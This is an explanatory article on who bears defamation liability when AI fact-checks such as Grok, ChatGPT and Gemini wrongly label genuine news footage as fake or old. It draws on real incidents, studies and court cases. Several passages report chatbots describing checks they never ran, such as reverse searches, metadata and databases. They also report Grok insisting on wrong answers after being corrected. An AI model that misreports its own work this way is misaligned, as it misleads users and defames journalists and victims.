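# Who is liable when an AI fact-check wrongly calls accurate reporting fake

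## How AI fact-checks are made and what defamation law asks

An AI fact-check is an AI-generated answer about whether a claim, image, video or news report is true or authentic. People get these answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Many of the answers are right, but some wrongly label accurate reporting as fake, old or staged. The newspaper or photographer then faces a false public statement about their work that no human wrote.

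Defamation is the branch of law closest to that injury. It covers false statements of fact about an identifiable person or organisation that reach someone else and harm the subject's reputation. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on exactly these facts, so the answer to who is liable has to come from related cases: chatbots that invented crimes, publishers that sued human fact-checkers, and European rulings on whether an AI answer is the company's own statement.

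### From question to verdict

On X, a fact-check usually begins when a user who doubts a post replies to it, tags @grok and asks something like "is this true?". In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with the bot from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies inside existing threads. They classed 17.8% of requests as fact-checks, but the share depends on the sample and the definition. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports 21.7% for August to November 2025, while *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and the rival service Perplexity, reports 7.6%. Even the lowest share would amount to a large number of fact-checks, since Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025.

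The system has the question and the thread, and according to X's help page it then decides case by case whether to search public X posts and the web as well. Some verdicts therefore rest on a fresh search and others on what the model learned in training. The search results vary in quality. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes replies about the 2026 Middle East conflict that correctly cited professional fact-checkers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Grok draws on Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate. The Indian fact-checkers at Alt News point out that the material it searches also includes viral false posts.

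Then the language model writes the answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from all the text in front of it, including standing instructions from the developer. xAI, the company behind Grok (now named SpaceXAI on its code page), publishes the instructions for the @grok bot. In July 2025, after the bot had posted hateful replies, the @grok account said that instructions to match the tone and context of a thread had led the bot to prioritize earlier posts in it (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Fact-checks could be affected in the same way. If twenty people in a thread have already written that a video is fake, their posts can be part of the text from which the model continues.

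The reply then appears publicly under the post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a median delay of 59 seconds in their sample from early 2026, which leaves no time for an editor to review the reply. Few people see a typical reply. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But an outlet that gets a wrong verdict has little hope of a visible correction on X. The platform displays a Community Note only if the note flags a post as misleading, so a note confirming that the outlet's video is genuine can never appear beneath it. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none. A note against Grok's own reply is possible in principle, but notes on replies are rare. Of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about, one carried a displayed note.

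Google users may not have asked for a verdict. When someone searches for a news event, the system retrieves pages through Google's ordinary search ranking, runs related queries of its own, and generates a summary with links, according to Google's guide for website owners. Users cannot switch the feature off, and it can appear when they search with an image, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. In *AI Overviews* (2024), Google wrote that it aimed not to show the summaries for hard news topics. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) said only that they "may not appear" for breaking stories.

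### Why the verdict is not a forensic check

A forensic examiner checks a photograph's embedded time and camera data, looks for traces of editing and for earlier copies that match it pixel for pixel, and often calls the photographer. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports what happened when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten authentic agency photographs. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words, although one description can fit many pictures. An OpenAI model mistook a house in Morocco, wrecked in the 2023 earthquake, for a shelled home in Ukraine because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both. Grok placed a flood in Valencia in Venice because of a passer-by's "Venice Beach" shirt. Of 280 answers, 14 correctly gave the place, date and photographer, and every model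 labelled at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated.

The reasons AI tools gave for these verdicts were sometimes false. GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's picture from Gaza AI-generated, claiming that a thorough reverse search had found it in no reputable outlet. Microsoft's Copilot listed metadata it had not extracted and databases it had not consulted. A language model generates a description of a check word by word, like any other sentence, so it can describe a check that never took place. Treating footage as fake because no other outlet has it does the most harm to exclusive footage, which by definition only one outlet has.

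This field has one real technical check. When a user uploads a picture to the Gemini app and asks whether AI made it, the software looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools embed, and then adds "its own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Search Engine Journal reported that Google extended the check to its image search tools and added support for Content Credentials, a standard for signed records of where a file came from. A watermark is good evidence that AI made an image, but its absence proves little because other generators may not use it. Watermark detectors also can't show whether genuine footage is from this week or from 2017.

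An AI fact-check can be wrong even when it links to a source, because the model may have misread the source. Google conceded in 2024 that this had happened with some of its AI overviews. Many answers give no identifiable source at all. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to unnamed reports or searches. A confident tone does not show that an answer is right, and X's help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". Telling the bot that it is wrong may work within a thread. An Alt News journalist, for example, got Grok to correct the location of a hit-and-run by posting the police statement. But this does not reliably change the answers other people get later because, as an expert named Diesbach told AFP (2025), the training data and tuning stay the same.

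The error rate of these verdicts is harder to establish than the examples suggest. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok's record on war footage looks worse. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an analysis of about 130,000 posts, found inaccurate and contradictory answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, logged 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini models in five months of 2026. In most cases the model accepted a fake or misdescribed clip as real, but Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models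 through a channel for developers, and that the consumer version debunked the same claims. OpenAI raised a similar complaint about the channel. Answers change with the version, the day and the phrasing, so a claimant needs a copy of the exact answer a reader saw.

### The chain of parties

The discussion from here on uses an invented case. The Harrow Creek Courier, a small weekly paper, posts a video of water pouring through a hospital ward, which its photographer Dana Reyes shot the night before. A reader tags a chatbot and asks whether the video is real. The chatbot replies that the footage is from 2019 and shows another town, and that the Courier is passing it off as new. A second reader copies the reply into a local group with 4,000 members. The next day a shop cancels its advertising in the paper.

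The Courier and Reyes are separate possible claimants, since a reply that damages the paper may not identify the photographer. The possible defendants are the developer, which trained the model and wrote its instructions, and the platform, which carried the answer to the public. Google is both developer and platform. With Grok, the roles of xAI and X are harder to separate.

The AI's answer may rely on a source, such as an old post that wrongly dates the video, and the post's author can be liable for it. If the model instead misread an accurate 2019 article about a different flood, the article's author has done nothing wrong. The reader who asked the AI is an unlikely defendant, because a person asking a question normally asserts nothing. But Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of the queries to Grok as rhetorical or as not questions at all, and a query like "@grok why does the Courier fake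 its videos?" is an accusation. The reader who copied the reply is more exposed to liability, because under ordinary defamation law a person who repeats a false statement is responsible for it as if they had made it.

### The elements of a claim

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things a defamation claimant must prove in the United States: publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the claimant, fault, and harm to reputation.

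Publication is the easiest element to establish. It requires only one reader other than the claimant, so if the law treats the AI company as the speaker, giving the answer to the person who asked may be enough. The copy in the local group is a further publication by someone else.

The statement must be about the claimant and must damage its reputation. The Courier's case is strong here because the reply accuses the paper of deceiving its readers. Without that accusation, the reply would only be wrong about a video's date, and the Courier would have to argue that anyone reading it under the paper's own post would conclude that the paper had lied or been careless. That is a fair reading, but a court would have to accept it. If a falsehood harms a product rather than a reputation, the claim may instead be injurious falsehood, which usually requires proof of financial loss.

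The Courier should have little trouble proving falsity, since Reyes has the original file and the hospital knows when it flooded, but the burden of proof is still on the paper. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court required private claimants to prove falsity when they sue the media over a matter of public concern. It left open whether the same rule applies to defendants outside the media, and an AI company might or might not describe itself as one.

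Most plaintiffs who sue AI companies for defamation in the United States are likely to struggle to prove fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth, a standard called actual malice. National broadcasters will often count as public figures, weekly papers may or may not, and freelance photographers often will not.

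Both standards were developed for human speakers. Nobody at the company read the sentence about the Courier before it appeared, so nobody there knew it was false, and Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible to attribute knowledge or doubt to a model that predicts words. Negligence is more open to argument. The Courier could argue that a careful company would not let a bot date breaking-news video without a reverse image search. The company would point to its warnings, its work on reducing errors, and figures like the one that puts Grok-3 almost level with professional fact-checkers.

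A complaint may affect the company's liability for later answers. The law normally measures fault at the moment of publication, as Quinn Emanuel notes, so a later complaint does not make an innocent publication culpable. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. If the Courier sends proof on Monday that its reporting is accurate and the bot repeats the accusation on Tuesday, the company has arguably published it again, this time after receiving the proof.

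The final element, harm, is the cancelled advertising, if the shop cancelled because of the reply. Without a provable loss, the claimant needs presumed damages, which on matters of public concern generally require proof of actual malice, even when the claimant is a private person. A reply with 20 views is a poor basis for a large award, but the people who see it may well believe it. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks shifted beliefs roughly as much as professional ones do.

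### England and Germany

Under the Defamation Act 2013, which applies in England and Wales, a claimant does not have to prove that the statement was false, because the defendant has to prove that it was substantially true. The claimant does not have to show fault either. Careful work can help a defendant who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, but that defence fits badly when nobody considered the statement before it was published. The Act does, however, require serious harm to reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss, so losing one advertiser might not be enough.

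In Germany, a court can order a party to stop making an unlawful false statement even if that party was not at fault, but damages require intent or negligence. A claimant who mainly wants the statement removed can therefore avoid the American argument about what the company knew. German courts generally require whoever made a damaging factual claim about another to prove it true, and they ease that burden for speakers who researched a matter of public interest with proper care.

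### Fact and opinion

Defamation law in all three countries distinguishes statements of fact, which can be true or false, from opinions, which it protects much more strongly. The leading US case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), in which the Supreme Court declined to exempt everything phrased as opinion. On matters of public concern, the statement must be provable as false, but an opinion can still be grounds for a suit if it implies false facts. Adding "in my opinion" to "Jones is a liar" therefore does not by itself protect the speaker.

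"This footage is from 2017" is a statement of fact, because a file, a witness or an earlier copy can show whether the date is right. A defamation claim over such a sentence is weakest on whether it defames anyone, as with the Courier's video above.

The meaning of "this is fake" depends on the conversation. When someone asks whether a photograph is real, the reply "this is fake" means that the event did not happen or that the picture is fabricated, and both can be checked. In an argument about a newspaper's politics, "fake" may be just an insult. An AI fact-check is almost always the first kind of statement, because a user has asked whether something is authentic.

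"This looks staged" is hard to classify as fact or opinion. If the answer lists what it relies on, such as spotless uniforms and people facing the camera, and the picture does show those things, readers can judge for themselves and a court would probably see an opinion. If the answer relies on a reverse search that never took place, the conclusion may still be an opinion, but the claim about the search is a false statement of fact. Words like "likely" and "appears to be", which the chatbots in the Tow Center's test used freely, do not by themselves make a statement an opinion. In English law, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, which is hard to apply to a company whose software wrote the sentence.

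Courts also consider how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context, including any warnings. AI companies rely heavily on this argument, and one has already won a case in Georgia with it.

### Two shields for intermediaries

A defamation claim that meets every requirement can still fail because of who the defendant is. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing that information. A chatbot's developer is therefore protected only if the chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information. The reader who copied the reply about the Courier could also try to invoke Section 230, since it covers users.

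The EU's counterpart is the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the regulation on online intermediaries. It frees a service from liability for content its users store, as long as the service does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Grok's reply appears on X alongside users' posts, but no user wrote it, and courts in Hamburg and Munich have treated AI answers as the company's own statements.

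## Real news images that chatbots called old or fake

The closest real case to the Courier's flood video involves aerial footage of a crowd in Boston. On Saturday 18 October 2025, opponents of President Trump held "No Kings" rallies across the United States, and the cable channel MSNBC broadcast footage of that day's rally on Boston Common. By the end of Sunday, Grok had wrongly told X users several times that the footage dated from 2017, pro-Trump influencers were sharing its answer as proof of deception, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had accused Democrats of passing off an old video as new.

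### The Boston crowd

The wrong date seems to have started with a different program, a bot that drafts Community Notes on X. X has allowed AI bots to do this since September 2025. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who is not already a contributor can run one, and X cannot see how the bot works. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on a post of the MSNBC clip. The draft, reproduced by the US fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025), began "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally", said that the rally had drawn tens of thousands, and linked to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra of BBC Verify found that none of the links supported the date.

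X shows a draft note only to contributors, who rate it, and this one was never approved. Users still publicly shared screenshots of it, which included the words "Not shown on X", and Grok began giving 2017 as the date.

Copeland and colleagues wrote only that Grok's claim "appears" to come from the note. They asked xAI for an explanation and reported none. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong, though. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) describes Grok replies that cited a community note, along with "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist. Grok was also known to rely on community notes. During the Israel-Iran war four months earlier, DFRLab found that Grok began citing a correct, public note on an AI-generated airport video within a minute of the note's first recorded appearance, and cited it 67 times. The Boston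 note was neither correct nor public.

A later Grok reply instead attributed the error to superficial similarities to archived footage. A chatbot's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, for the same reason that Copilot's list of imaginary checks was. The source of the error still matters, because if it was the note, then an outside developer's bot invented the date and Grok repeated it, which could change who is liable.

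The accusation grew as people shared it. On Sunday an X account called ThePatriotOasis posted the clip with the draft note in the corner. The account wrote that analysts were calling it "the biggest FRAUD in American history" and that MSNBC had wanted to fake a massive turnout. The draft note had said neither thing, and its mention of the tens of thousands present contradicted the claim about turnout. Cruz reshared a post by Senator Elizabeth Warren that contained the footage and asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". According to Columbia Journalism Review, he based his post on screenshots of the note, not on Grok.

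The best record of what the claim did to MSNBC's reputation comes from Alaska. Cole's *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* follows a video that the commentator Suzanne Downing posted on Facebook on a Sunday morning. Downing said MSNBC had been "caught red-handed" and added that the pictures came from a particular 2017 programme and that the channel had quietly deleted them. Neither detail appeared in the note or in any evidence. By Monday morning the video had more than 700 shares and over 200 comments. Many commenters believed it, and some extended the charge to other coverage of the protests, including in Anchorage. Cole traces the false claim to Grok, but Downing credited "awesome people on X" and Community Notes researchers, so a claimant would have to show that her claim came from Grok before it could hold the chatbot responsible for this damage.

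Three newsrooms established the date. Copeland and colleagues ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copy older than the rally. Copeland noted that such a search is not conclusive, since old footage that nobody had put online would also look new, so the team compared the clip with local stations' pictures and found the same signs, tent and stage. PolitiFact (2025), another US fact-checker, used a television monitoring service to date the broadcast to about 11:35 a.m. on 18 October, and found similar views that day on four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire. Lead Stories used landmarks to show that the crowd at the 2017 event, a counter-protest against a "free speech" rally, had stood in a different part of the Common. MSNBC's publicist confirmed the date to Lead Stories by email.

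The software issued corrections quickly, while the people did so slowly or not at all. Cole found Grok retractions within hours. After a member of the BBC team posted on X, Grok's replies began citing BBC Verify. The note-writing bot also published a correction with a picture of its faulty draft. PolitiFact reported that Cruz's post had disappeared by 21 October and that his office had not answered its questions. Downing had not retracted anything when Cole wrote.

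Nobody has published evidence that MSNBC lost viewers or advertisers over the episode, and the channel's only recorded response is the publicist's email. The error appeared in an AI-written note on X. Since then, AI authors' share of the notes X displays has risen from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception.

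### The photograph from Gaza City

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photojournalist for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users asked Grok about the picture, it wrongly identified it as a photograph of a child in Yemen in 2018. Aymeric Caron, a member of the French parliament, had posted the photograph, and other users accused him of spreading disinformation.

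RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, a March 2026 report by the Irish broadcaster, says that when people objected, Grok answered, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources", and repeated the same wrong answer the next day. The false date in the Boston case plausibly came from someone else's note, but no comparable source has emerged for the Yemen claim, so that error looks much more like the model's own.

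The error most visibly discredited Caron, rather than the photographer or AFP, because he had shared the picture publicly. The reply about Yemen did not accuse AFP of anything, although anyone who believed it would have to conclude that the agency's caption was false. The recorded harm is the accusation against Caron. There is no figure for lost votes, income or followers, and RTÉ mentions no complaint or lawsuit by him or AFP.

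On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl seeking food at a community kitchen in Gaza. Grok told users that the photo showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. According to RTÉ, users repeated the claim and called for the authentic picture to be labelled misinformation.

### Los Angeles, London, Bondi and Glasgow

The Los Angeles case involved ChatGPT as well as Grok. In June 2025 President Trump sent the National Guard to the city during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June Governor Gavin Newsom posted two photographs of soldiers asleep on a floor, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published the same day. An X user then posted a ChatGPT answer that placed the scene at Kabul airport during the American evacuation of Afghanistan. The answer included details that made it look researched, including a title for the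 photo set, a date of 19 August 2021 attributed to "metadata", and a first publication in a US military image library. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched that library and found neither picture. Reverse image searches found no copies from before 9 June. Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan.

Dirks, writing for the misinformation monitor NewsGuard, reports that conservative accounts used the claim to accuse Newsom of deception, while others said AI had made the images. The pictures were exclusive to the *Chronicle*, so the claim also cast doubt on the newspaper, though the recorded attacks targeted Newsom. The user who posted the ChatGPT answer took it back after finding the *Chronicle* story. Tuquero mentions no correction by either chatbot.

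People had reason to keep asking chatbots. Old footage circulates during crises, so "this is from years ago" is often the right answer. During the same protests, Cruz shared footage of street violence, and Grok correctly replied that it was probably from May 2020, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

On 13 September 2025 the Metropolitan Police posted video of officers holding back a crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally on Whitehall in London. Grok attributed it to an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020, and some widely shared posts repeated the claim. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) confirmed the location from a statue of the Duke of Devonshire visible in the clip. The force itself replied on X that the scene was "quite obviously not Trafalgar Square" and attached a labelled comparison of the two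 places. Grok later acknowledged the mistake to one user, and it had given the right date in many other replies.

On 14 December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Some social media users claimed that a survivor photographed with blood on his face, a private person, was a "crisis actor", someone paid to pretend to be a victim. They shared a Grok response that labelled the authentic photograph "staged" or "fake". According to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), NewsGuard also found people circulating an AI-made picture of someone applying red paint to the survivor's face. Grok's answer gave people who already doubted the photograph something to cite.

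Grok also said that the verified clip of Ahmed al Ahmed, who wrested a gun from one of the attackers, was an old video of a man climbing a palm tree and "may be staged". It mistook a third scene for a cyclone, then corrected itself after a user pressed it. AFP does not report that Grok corrected its answer about the survivor, or that anyone filed a complaint or lawsuit. xAI responded to AFP's request for comment with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

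Accusing a named shooting victim of faking his wounds is about as damaging as a false fact-check can be. It is also closer to ordinary defamation than any of the other cases, because the accusation is about the survivor himself. He does not have to persuade a court that a claim about a video's date was really about him.

An X account posted video of the March 2026 fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Grok accepted the caption, then said the video showed an older fire in Tel Aviv, which was also wrong. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that when another user asked about a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire, Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated. Full Fact matched the street and found the same details in other pictures from the scene. Grok later posted an apology for misidentifying the video.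 Nobody seems to have accused a particular outlet or photographer of anything, which makes this the weakest of the incidents as a legal claim.

Another exchange that month suggests that a complaint may achieve little. A real video from Tehran showed fire running along drainage channels beside a boulevard after Israeli strikes. Grok said it was footage of a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users posted pictures of the 2017 fire for comparison and added corrective notes to the reply. Then Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told the bot to revise its answer. Grok responded, "Real events yes, this video no," according to RTÉ. Days earlier, Elon Musk, who owns X, had urged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

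RTÉ also cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat on footage from a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a missile strike killed at least 160 people. Grok attributed the footage to a 2021 attack in Kabul, while some users were claiming the strike had never happened.

None of the reporting on these incidents mentions a lawsuit. The Metropolitan Police objected publicly, MSNBC issued its short denial, and in the other cases the pressure came from journalists and ordinary users. One likely reason is that the harm consists of accusations, and nobody has measured the damage they did.

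*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found in an experiment that AI fact-checks lowered people's belief in true headlines when the AI had wrongly marked them false. That study used models from three years ago. A newer experiment, *@Grok Is This True?*, found that people's responses to a verdict split along party lines once they knew it came from Grok. A false verdict from Grok may therefore reduce belief mainly among readers already inclined to distrust the outlet.

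### How often it happens

An AI fact-check can call real material fake, as with the Bondi survivor, or accept fake material as real. A chatbot that answered "real" to every question would be useless, but it would never call a photographer's real image fake. A single accuracy score is therefore a poor measure of the risk to news organisations.

Full Fact logged 39 major errors in a trial it published in August 2026. From February onwards, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 just before publishing, then again afterwards. The first round produced 33 of the errors and the second produced six. Only a few involve genuine material that a model called fake or old. Besides the market fire in the Emirates, these include the Glasgow video, which ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro both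 dated to 2024; a video of a community event in Blackburn, which Gemini 2.5 Pro took for a parish council meeting of December 2020; and a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia, which the same model dated to September 2023.

That is limited reassurance, because Full Fact was asking about the kind of claims fact-checkers investigate, which mostly turn out to be false. The models therefore had few chances to reject something true. Full Fact also does not give the total number of questions, so no error rate can be calculated from the 39 errors, either for true claims called false or for false claims called true.

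For Grok, at least, the testing through developers' channels that the companies object to may overstate how well the public bot performs. In a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* found that the developer versions agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did.

Three 2026 studies tested models on a known mix of real and AI-generated images and reported separately how often the models called real images fake and AI-generated images real. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-generated images of items such as notices, receipts and screenshots, and 450 real images of the same types. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) drew about 21,700 images from posts with Community Notes, half of them AI-generated and half real pictures with misleading captions. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four models on 1,400 images that might serve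 as legal evidence, 200 of them real.

| Model | Study | AI images it caught | Real images it called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Yang and colleagues | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yang and colleagues | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yang and colleagues | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yang and colleagues | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 52.3% | 21.2% |
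| GPT-5.1 | *Can You Trust What You See?* | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *Can You Trust What You See?* | 58% | 0% |

Most of these models mistake fake images for real ones far more often than the reverse. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, the four models made 800 decisions about real images and never called one synthetic. NewsGuard got a similar result with video, The Decoder reported in January 2026. Grok failed to recognise 95% of clips made with OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph authentic after ChatGPT and Gemini had rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

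Grok is the exception in the last column, and it is also the bot that publishes its verdicts under other people's posts. In Yang and colleagues' test, Grok 4.3 labeled real images "AI-generated" almost as often as AI images, so the label barely helped tell them apart. The real images were documents and screenshots, not news photographs, and the researchers had edited some of them to add examples of rarer styles. The images in *The Synthetic Media Shift* are closer to what people ask about on X, but their labels come from Community Notes, which can be wrong.

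The test by CJR and the Tow Center is still the most direct one for news photographs, though it used only ten pictures and models from the summer of 2025. The worst performer, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, called six of the ten genuine agency photographs AI-generated. Some models gave different answers for the downloaded file and a screenshot of the same picture.

Dedicated detection tools also mistake real images for AI-generated ones. For NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic images related to the Iran war through five such tools. Ten of the 75 verdicts were "AI-generated", six from ScamAI, three from ZeroGPT and one from AI or Not. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on the real images, but they were the worst of the five at spotting pictures that AI had substantially altered. Outside the test, X users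 had cited a 96.9% score from Hive to dismiss a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, which someone seems to have lightly filtered.

A larger gap in this research is that no one seems to have published a rate for how often chatbots call genuine news footage old. All these false-alarm figures are for the verdict "AI-generated", but chatbots called the Boston footage, the Gaza photographs and the Whitehall video "old" or "from somewhere else". A model can pass every test in the table and still put a new picture in the wrong year. The Tow Center found that chatbots seldom got a photograph's place, date and photographer all right, which suggests that dating a picture is harder than telling whether it is AI-generated, but that finding counts incomplete answers along with wrong ones.

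How often a "fake" verdict is wrong depends as much on the mix of images as on the model's error rate. If one picture in ten were AI-generated and a model performed as Grok 4.1 Fast did, then out of 1,000 pictures it would correctly flag 52 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 190 of the 900 real ones. Nearly four in five of its "fake" verdicts would be mistaken. Almost all the pictures a news agency sends out are genuine, so almost every "fake" verdict on them would be wrong, even from a much better model.

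The mix is more even on X, where Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of the posts it gave a clear verdict on to be true. They then had Perplexity's search-based model check a sample. Among the posts that model could resolve, it agreed with 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts. The remaining fifth may include accurate reporting that Grok rejected, but they are not all Grok's errors, because Perplexity makes mistakes too.

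Most of those requests were about written claims, and only about 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic. The data were a 10% sample of requests that used a few set phrases over two months. Scaling up gives roughly 15,000 public verdicts on images and videos, excluding requests that were worded differently or made in private.

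## Lawsuits over human fact-checks that rated reporting false

Publishers and commentators have sued human fact-checkers who rated their work false. The three suits most similar to the case of the Harrow Creek Courier, the fictional weekly whose flood video a chatbot called old, all arose from Facebook's fact-checking programme. Courts in California and Delaware dismissed two of them. A German court ruled for the publisher in the third, under unfair competition law rather than defamation law.

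Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, paid outside organisations to review posts and rate them "False", "Partly False" or "Missing Context", among other ratings. Meta defined the ratings and the fact-checkers chose which one to apply. Facebook then labelled the post, linked it to the fact-checker's article and showed it to fewer people. Pages that kept sharing material rated false could lose the right to advertise.

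### John Stossel's climate videos

In September 2020 John Stossel, an American journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted a video there about that year's forest fires in California. He accepted that climate change had made things worse but concluded that bad policies were the main cause. Science Feedback, a French non-profit, rated the video "Missing Context", and Facebook added the sentence "Independent fact-checkers say the information could mislead people". Two clicks led to a Science Feedback article that examined the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change" and called it misleading. Stossel objected that he had never made that claim.

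In April 2021 Stossel reposted an older video, "Are We Doomed?", in which a panel disputed what he calls climate alarmism. This time the label was "Partly False", with a note that fact-checkers had found "some factual inaccuracies". He sued Meta and Science Feedback for defamation. He said the fire video had drawn nearly 1.2 million views before the label and almost none after it, and that the second label had cut his advertising income by nearly half, from about $10,000 a month.

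In October 2022 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022) without letting Stossel amend his complaint. The judge reasoned that a rating reflects a subjective judgment about how accurate and reliable a video is. Calling the process a "fact-check" did not make the rating a statement of objective fact, and the fact-checkers did not have to label it as opinion.

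That is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a court can often check whether a video contains factual inaccuracies. The other grounds are stronger. Science Feedback's two articles set out their evidence and reasoning, and Stossel did not identify a false sentence in either. American law protects an opinion based on disclosed facts unless those facts are false and demeaning. Stossel's only argument against the "Partly False" label was that his video contained no false facts.

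The judge also found that the disputed statement was about the video, not Stossel. The article attributed the claim to the video and did not imply that Stossel had made it himself. This finding alone was enough to defeat his first complaint. The judge cited *Hayes v. Facebook*, in which a notice calling a link malicious was not a statement about the person who had posted it.

Meta had also argued that the suit was barred by Section 230, the US law that shields services carrying other people's information, and that it could not be responsible for labels Science Feedback had chosen. The court decided neither point. It also did not decide whether anyone had acted with actual malice, although Stossel accepted for the purposes of the motions that he was a public figure, so the case sets no standard for how careful a fact-checker has to be. The Climate Litigation Database's *Stossel v. Meta Platforms,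 Inc* page lists no step after the dismissal.

The court granted the defendants' motions under California's "anti-SLAPP" statute, which is meant to end weak lawsuits over public debate early. That allowed them to ask for their legal fees from Stossel. An AI company sued in California over a public reply about the news would presumably file the same motion.

In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2022) wrote that Facebook needs to explain its fact-checks, but that explanations give unhappy users something to sue over, so services have a reason to say less. Stossel's first complaint did arise from the explanatory article, but the articles were also a large part of why the defendants won.

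### Candace Owens and the "Hoax Alert"

On 29 March 2020 Candace Owens, a conservative American commentator, wrote on Facebook that officials were overstating deaths from COVID-19. She relied on an article by John Lee, a British pathologist, about how the United Kingdom counted them. Three days later Lead Stories, which later helped date the Boston footage, published a fact-check with "Hoax Alert" above the headline and the word "False" across a picture of Owens's post. Facebook added a warning. USA Today then rated a second Owens post, about flu deaths, false. In June Facebook stopped Owens from advertising because her page had repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers rated false.

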